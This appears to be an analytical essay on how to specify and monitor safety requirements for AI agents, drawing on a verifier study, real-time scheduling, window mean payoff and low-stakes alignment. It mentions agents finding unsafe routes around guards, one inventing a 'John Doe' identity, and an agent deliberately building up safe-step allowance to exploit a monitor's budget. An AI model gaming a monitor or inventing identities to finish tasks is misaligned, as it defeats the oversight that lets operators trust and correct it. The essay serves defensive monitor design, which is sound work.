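Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) report in *The Verifier Tax* that a guard blocked 94% of unsafe actions, yet agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly in most settings. They ran two small open-weight models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, on τ-bench's airline and retail tasks, for 2,970 episodes in total. One version of each agent had no guard. In the other two, the same language model also checked each proposed action and could reject it with an explanation. One of these guards used only general principles, and the other also had the company's policy rules. After three rejections in a turn, the system accepted the last proposal anyway.

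The table shows the share of tasks each agent completed both safely and correctly. The share completed correctly, whether safely or not, is in brackets.

| Model and tasks | No verifier | General verifier | Verifier with policy rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 0.0% (22.7%) | 0.7% (25.3%) | 0.0% (23.3%) |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 0.0% (21.2%) | 0.0% (20.0%) | 0.6% (21.5%) |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 0.7% (28.7%) | 5.3% (26.0%) | 4.7% (25.3%) |
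| GLM-4-9B, retail | 2.6% (4.9%) | 4.4% (5.5%) | 2.9% (5.5%) |

Safe completion was already below 3% without a verifier, so blocking didn't cause the low figures. If anything, the verifiers raised them slightly. Dantas and colleagues attribute the result to agents finding other unsafe routes. In the paper's main example of this, the agent logged in as an invented "John Doe" after the user declined to give personal details. But that example comes from the version without a verifier, so the agent wasn't reacting to a block.

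The 94% figure is the share of rule-breaking proposals that the verifier intercepted for GPT-OSS-20B on retail tasks, so three rejections in one turn count three times. It probably excludes many of the violations found in the paper's audit, such as invented identifiers. With either verifier, about 70 of this model's 345 retail episodes still ended in an unsafe success, and each of those contained at least one violation that got through. If those violations were only 6% of the total, the verifier must have blocked more than 1,000 others, but the paper reports only 2,414 series of rejections, nearly all consisting of a single rejection, across all eight combinations of model, verifier and task type.

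The "tax" in the title refers to the extra computation. Agents with verifiers used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens (the units of text that a language model processes) as agents without. Sah and colleagues also emphasise that agents rarely recovered after a rejection. They count an agent as having recovered if it completed the task, which these models seldom did even without a rejection. Agents with verifiers succeeded in 18.7% of episodes with rejections but no tool errors, compared with 21.3% of episodes with neither.

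The results for Agent-C suggest that stronger models can do much better under enforcement, since Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 75.2% of its τ-bench tasks successfully and in compliance. The gap between 75.2% and 5% doesn't measure the effect of the model alone, because the two studies used different rules and Sah and colleagues counted invented identifiers as violations. A budget gate needs an agent that can find a safe way to continue the same task after a block. ContrAgent's SOPBench results don't show whether agents can do this, because they measure safety on forbidden tasks and success on permitted ones. A test would have to measure both on the same tasks.

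## When is a proportion the wrong safety requirement?

A proportion is the wrong requirement for actions so harmful that no number of safe steps can make up for them. Those actions need an absolute rule. A proportion can work for lesser failures, but a percentage over the whole trace allows all the unsafe steps to happen in a row, and it allows more of them the longer an agent has behaved well. Limiting how many of the most recent steps can be unsafe solves both problems.

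### Ten unsafe steps in a row

Suppose two agents each take 1,000 steps, 10 of them unsafe. The first agent's unsafe steps are steps 100, 200, 300 and so on, and the second agent's are the last ten. Both agents score 99%, and both meet a 99% requirement under the prefix reading, because the second agent's share of safe steps falls to 99% only at step 1,000. But if at least 90% of every 50 consecutive steps must be safe, only the first agent passes, because just 80% of the second agent's last 50 steps are safe.

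Clustering matters if something has to repair the damage between failures. A reviewer who can undo five bad edits in the time an agent takes 50 steps will keep up with an agent whose bad edits are spread out, but not with one that makes them in a cluster. If the failures are ten rude emails to ten different customers, their timing makes little difference.

Engineers of real-time systems, whose programs must finish each job by a deadline, have a similar problem. Many of these systems can tolerate an occasional missed deadline but not a long series of them. Bernat, Burns and Llamosí (2001), in *Weakly hard real-time systems*, therefore introduced constraints that limit the number of misses within a window. Vreman, Pazzaglia and colleagues (2021), in *Stability of Linear Systems under Extended Weakly-Hard Constraints*, restate the four types. In any K consecutive jobs, there must be

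- at most m misses (the *(m, K) constraint*);
- at least h met deadlines;
- at most m misses in a row;
- at least h met deadlines in a row.

The 90% requirement on 50-step windows is a (5, 50) constraint. It allows five unsafe steps in a row, and preventing that requires adding a constraint of the third type. The percentage alone also doesn't determine how strict a constraint is. Both (1, 10) and (5, 50) require 90%, but (1, 10) is stricter because any 50 steps consist of five blocks of ten, each with at most one unsafe step.

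Control engineers can use equations that describe a machine to work out which constraints are safe for it. Vreman and colleagues build an automaton that generates every permitted sequence of hits and misses, then test whether the controlled machine stays stable under all of them. *SAW* (2020) presents a tool that finds starting states from which a machine never leaves its safe region under a given (m, K) constraint. Nobody has such equations for an agent that edits files or answers customers, so m and K have to come from something else, such as how much work the reviewer can handle.

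#### Averages that must recover in time

Requiring a long-run share of safe steps gives even less protection against clustering. Suppose that in round n an agent takes n unsafe steps and then 99n safe ones. Its long-run share of safe steps is 99%, but in round 1,000 it takes 1,000 unsafe steps in a row.

Chatterjee, Doyen and colleagues (2013), in *Looking at Mean-Payoff and Total-Payoff through Windows*, strengthen long-run averages to rule out long runs of unsafe steps. Counting from any step, the average must reach the threshold within a fixed number of steps. If 80% of steps must be safe, an agent needs four safe steps to make up for one unsafe step, and eight to make up for two in a row. With a limit of ten steps, it can't take three unsafe steps in a row, because it would need twelve safe ones to make up for them.

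This is slightly weaker than a requirement on every ten-step window. For example, an agent might take one unsafe step, four safe ones, two unsafe ones and then only safe ones. It makes up for the first unsafe step by the fifth step and for the next two over the following ten, so it passes, even though only seven of its first ten steps are safe.

Windows are cumbersome to write out in LTL, but they can make controller synthesis easier. Chatterjee and colleagues give a polynomial-time algorithm for synthesizing a controller that faces an adversarial environment when windows are of moderate length. No polynomial-time algorithm is known for the same problem with the ordinary long-run average.

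Some versions of the window average combine a guaranteed minimum with a higher target. Gaba and Guha (2025), in *Optimising expectation with guarantees for window mean payoff in Markov decision processes*, maximise the expected window average while keeping the average above a threshold. Gaba (2026), in *Sure-almost-sure and Sure-limit-sure Window Mean Payoff in Markov Decision Processes*, requires one threshold in every possible run and a higher one with probability 1. For an agent, the two thresholds might be 80% and 95%. However, Gaba's requirement applies only from some point on, so an agent could meet it even after deleting a company's data on the first day. Chatterjee and colleagues also define a "direct" version that applies from the first step.

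### Allowance that builds up

An agent that has taken 9,900 safe steps can take 100 unsafe steps in a row and still meet a 99% requirement under the prefix reading, because 9,900/10,000 is exactly 99%. The budget gate described earlier would allow all 100. An agent that knows the rule could build up this allowance by reading harmless files. Even if the agent has no such plan, an attacker could take control of it after the 9,900 safe steps, and the monitor would report no violation until the 101st unsafe step.

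For a 99% requirement, each safe step adds 1 to the balance D and each unsafe step subtracts 99. A specifier can limit the allowance for unsafe steps that safe steps build up in several ways. A window ignores old steps, and a reset restarts the count at regular intervals. Discounting multiplies D by a factor slightly below 1, such as 0.999, before each update, so that old safe steps gradually count for less. A cap stops D from rising above a chosen maximum.

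| Rule at 99% | Unsafe steps allowed in a row after 9,900 safe ones | Safe steps needed before the next unsafe one |
|---|---|---|
| Prefix reading | 100 | 99 |
| Every window of 1,000 steps | 10 | 990 |
| Prefix reading, reset every 1,000 steps | 9 | 90 |
| Prefix reading, discount factor 0.999 | 10 | 100 |
| Prefix reading, D capped at 990 | 10 | 99 |

The window requires the longest recovery after a burst, but the monitor must store the positions of recent unsafe steps. Resets are natural for agents with separate episodes. They work less well if the requirement covers only the total for each block of 1,000 steps, because the agent can take ten unsafe steps at the end of one block and ten more at the start of the next. The prefix reading prevents this because the first 99 steps after each reset must be safe.

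Discounting and the cap each need only one stored number. Both can only lower D, so an agent that keeps the adjusted balance at or above 0 also meets the original 99% requirement. The cap seems better for most monitors because it uses whole numbers and is easier to explain.

All of these rules still let the agent choose which ten unsafe steps to take. If a single unsafe step can empty a bank account, allowing fewer of them doesn't help much.

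### One failure that outweighs the rest

An unweighted proportion counts a badly formatted file and a deleted database as one failure each. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that 0.8% of actions appeared to be irreversible in a sample of 998,481 tool calls made through the company's public API. With that mix, an agent that got every irreversible action wrong and everything else right would score 99.2%.

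Claude, Anthropic's own model, estimated the 0.8%, and the company couldn't inspect the underlying data by hand. Nearly half of the calls were for software engineering, so the share could be much higher for other work. Irreversible actions also aren't necessarily severe, since Anthropic's example is an email to a customer. Anthropic warns that such averages can obscure the riskiest deployments.

#### Weights

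One remedy is to give each failure a weight and limit the average weight per step. Suppose a formatting error has weight 1, a deleted database has weight 1,000, and the limit is 0.01 per step. The agent may then delete a database after 100,000 steps if it has had no other failures. Raising the weight increases the number of steps required, but the deletion is still eventually allowed. The weights also imply that 1,000 formatting errors are as bad as one lost database, which few database owners would accept. Weighting makes more sense when the harms have a common unit, such as money lost through wrong refunds.

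#### Separate limits

The US aviation regulator's guidance, the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), sets the permitted probability of a failure according to its severity. *AC 25.1309-1*, an encyclopedia article on this guidance, gives an average probability below 1 in 100,000 per flight hour for "major" failures and below 1 in a billion for "catastrophic" ones. It is also required that no single failure cause a catastrophe.

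Testing alone can't establish the lowest of these rates. Showing with 95% confidence that a failure rate is below 1 in a billion per hour would take about three billion hours of testing without a failure, by the approximation used earlier for episodes. Aircraft manufacturers can analyse how the parts of a system fail and combine the results, but nobody can yet analyse a language model in this way.

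The rule about single failures is easier to apply to agents. Suppose an agent wrongly tries to delete the backups in 1 of 10,000 episodes, and an independent guard misses 1 in 1,000 such attempts. The agent then deletes the backups in 1 of 10 million episodes. This calculation is wrong if the agent and the guard make the same mistakes, as two copies of one model often did in the tests by Bhardwaj and colleagues. The FAA guidance covers such common-cause failures in a separate section.

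The FAA also makes an exception for some equipment used in evacuations. It considers the probability of failure impossible to determine because too many factors can lead to an evacuation, so it accepts specific design features or reliability demonstrations instead of a probability. This exception seems relevant to agents because a company that can't estimate how often its agent would misuse a payment tool can still remove the tool or limit the amount the agent can spend.

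#### An absolute rule for some actions

An absolute rule can cover the irreversible actions while a proportion covers the rest:

G(irreversible → approved), and at least 95% of every 100 risky steps are safe.

Agent Behavioral Contracts similarly separate hard constraints from soft ones. How burdensome the absolute rule is depends on how often the agent needs approval. At Anthropic's average rate, a person would have to approve about eight calls in 1,000, which seems manageable. An agent whose main job is to email customers would need approval far more often, so its rule should probably cover a narrower class of actions.

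### Low stakes and high stakes

Some alignment researchers make a similar distinction between failures that average out and failures that don't. Paul Christiano's *Low-stakes alignment* calls a situation low-stakes if we care very little about any small number of decisions. In that case, only average behaviour matters, measured over periods much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain the system. Christiano treats handling catastrophes as a separate problem.

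His formal version uses three quantities. T is the number of decisions. ρ is the most that one decision can change the expected outcome if the system behaves well from then on. The delay k is the number of decisions between collecting data and deploying a system trained on it. The goal is a total loss, compared with an aligned system, of at most about

ρ · k · √T.

The average loss per decision is then about ρk/√T, which shrinks towards zero as T grows. The reasoning is that a system may do badly when its tasks change, but retraining on the new tasks corrects it, and the mistakes it makes in the meantime do little harm. Mathematicians have proved a bound of this form for simple ("convex") learning problems. For neural networks, Christiano argues only that a similar bound is plausible.

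The product ρk measures the damage the system can do before retraining takes effect, so it helps test whether a proportion is enough. *low vs high stakes alignment*, a later note that restates Christiano's division, suggests a delay of one to three months. If a company's agents take a million steps a day and the worst possible step costs one cent, the company could lose up to $300,000 during a one-month delay. The stakes are therefore low only if each harm is very small or if something can correct the agent much faster than retraining, such as a monitor that stops it.

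The same agent can be in a low-stakes setting at one company and a high-stakes setting at another. Backups, spending limits and delayed payments reduce ρ. If one action can destroy everything of value, ρ is as large as the total at stake, so the bound guarantees nothing.

Christiano warns that low stakes don't make a system harmless. A situation can deteriorate through thousands of small changes that people don't understand. Requiring a proportion of steps or episodes to be safe doesn't prevent this if the labeller considers each change safe.

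A reader later claimed in a comment on the post that existing techniques have largely solved the low-stakes problem and that the remaining danger comes from abrupt, irreversible actions, but gave no measurements. The first claim is hard to accept because, in the studies described earlier, agents with perfect scores on a benchmark had often broken its procedural rules.

### What absolute rules can't do

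A language model usually chooses its output partly at random, so even an agent with an independent 1 in 100,000 chance of a violation at each step will almost certainly commit one within a million steps. Nearly every agent with a long enough record would fail the requirement "the agent never attempts an unsafe action", so that requirement would not distinguish good agents from bad ones. "No unsafe action takes effect without approval" is more realistic, because a guard outside the model can enforce it for every action the guard recognises.

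Strict requirements can also worsen performance when nothing goes wrong. Vreman and colleagues note that engineers can avoid rare missed deadlines by running a controller less often, but this may make it perform worse in normal conditions. An agent that asks for approval before every file edit would have the same problem.

An absolute rule stays violated after the first violation, so it also gives no information about how the agent behaves afterwards. A monitor should therefore keep counting violations after it reports the first one, so that the people deciding whether to stop, repair or restart the agent know how it has behaved since.
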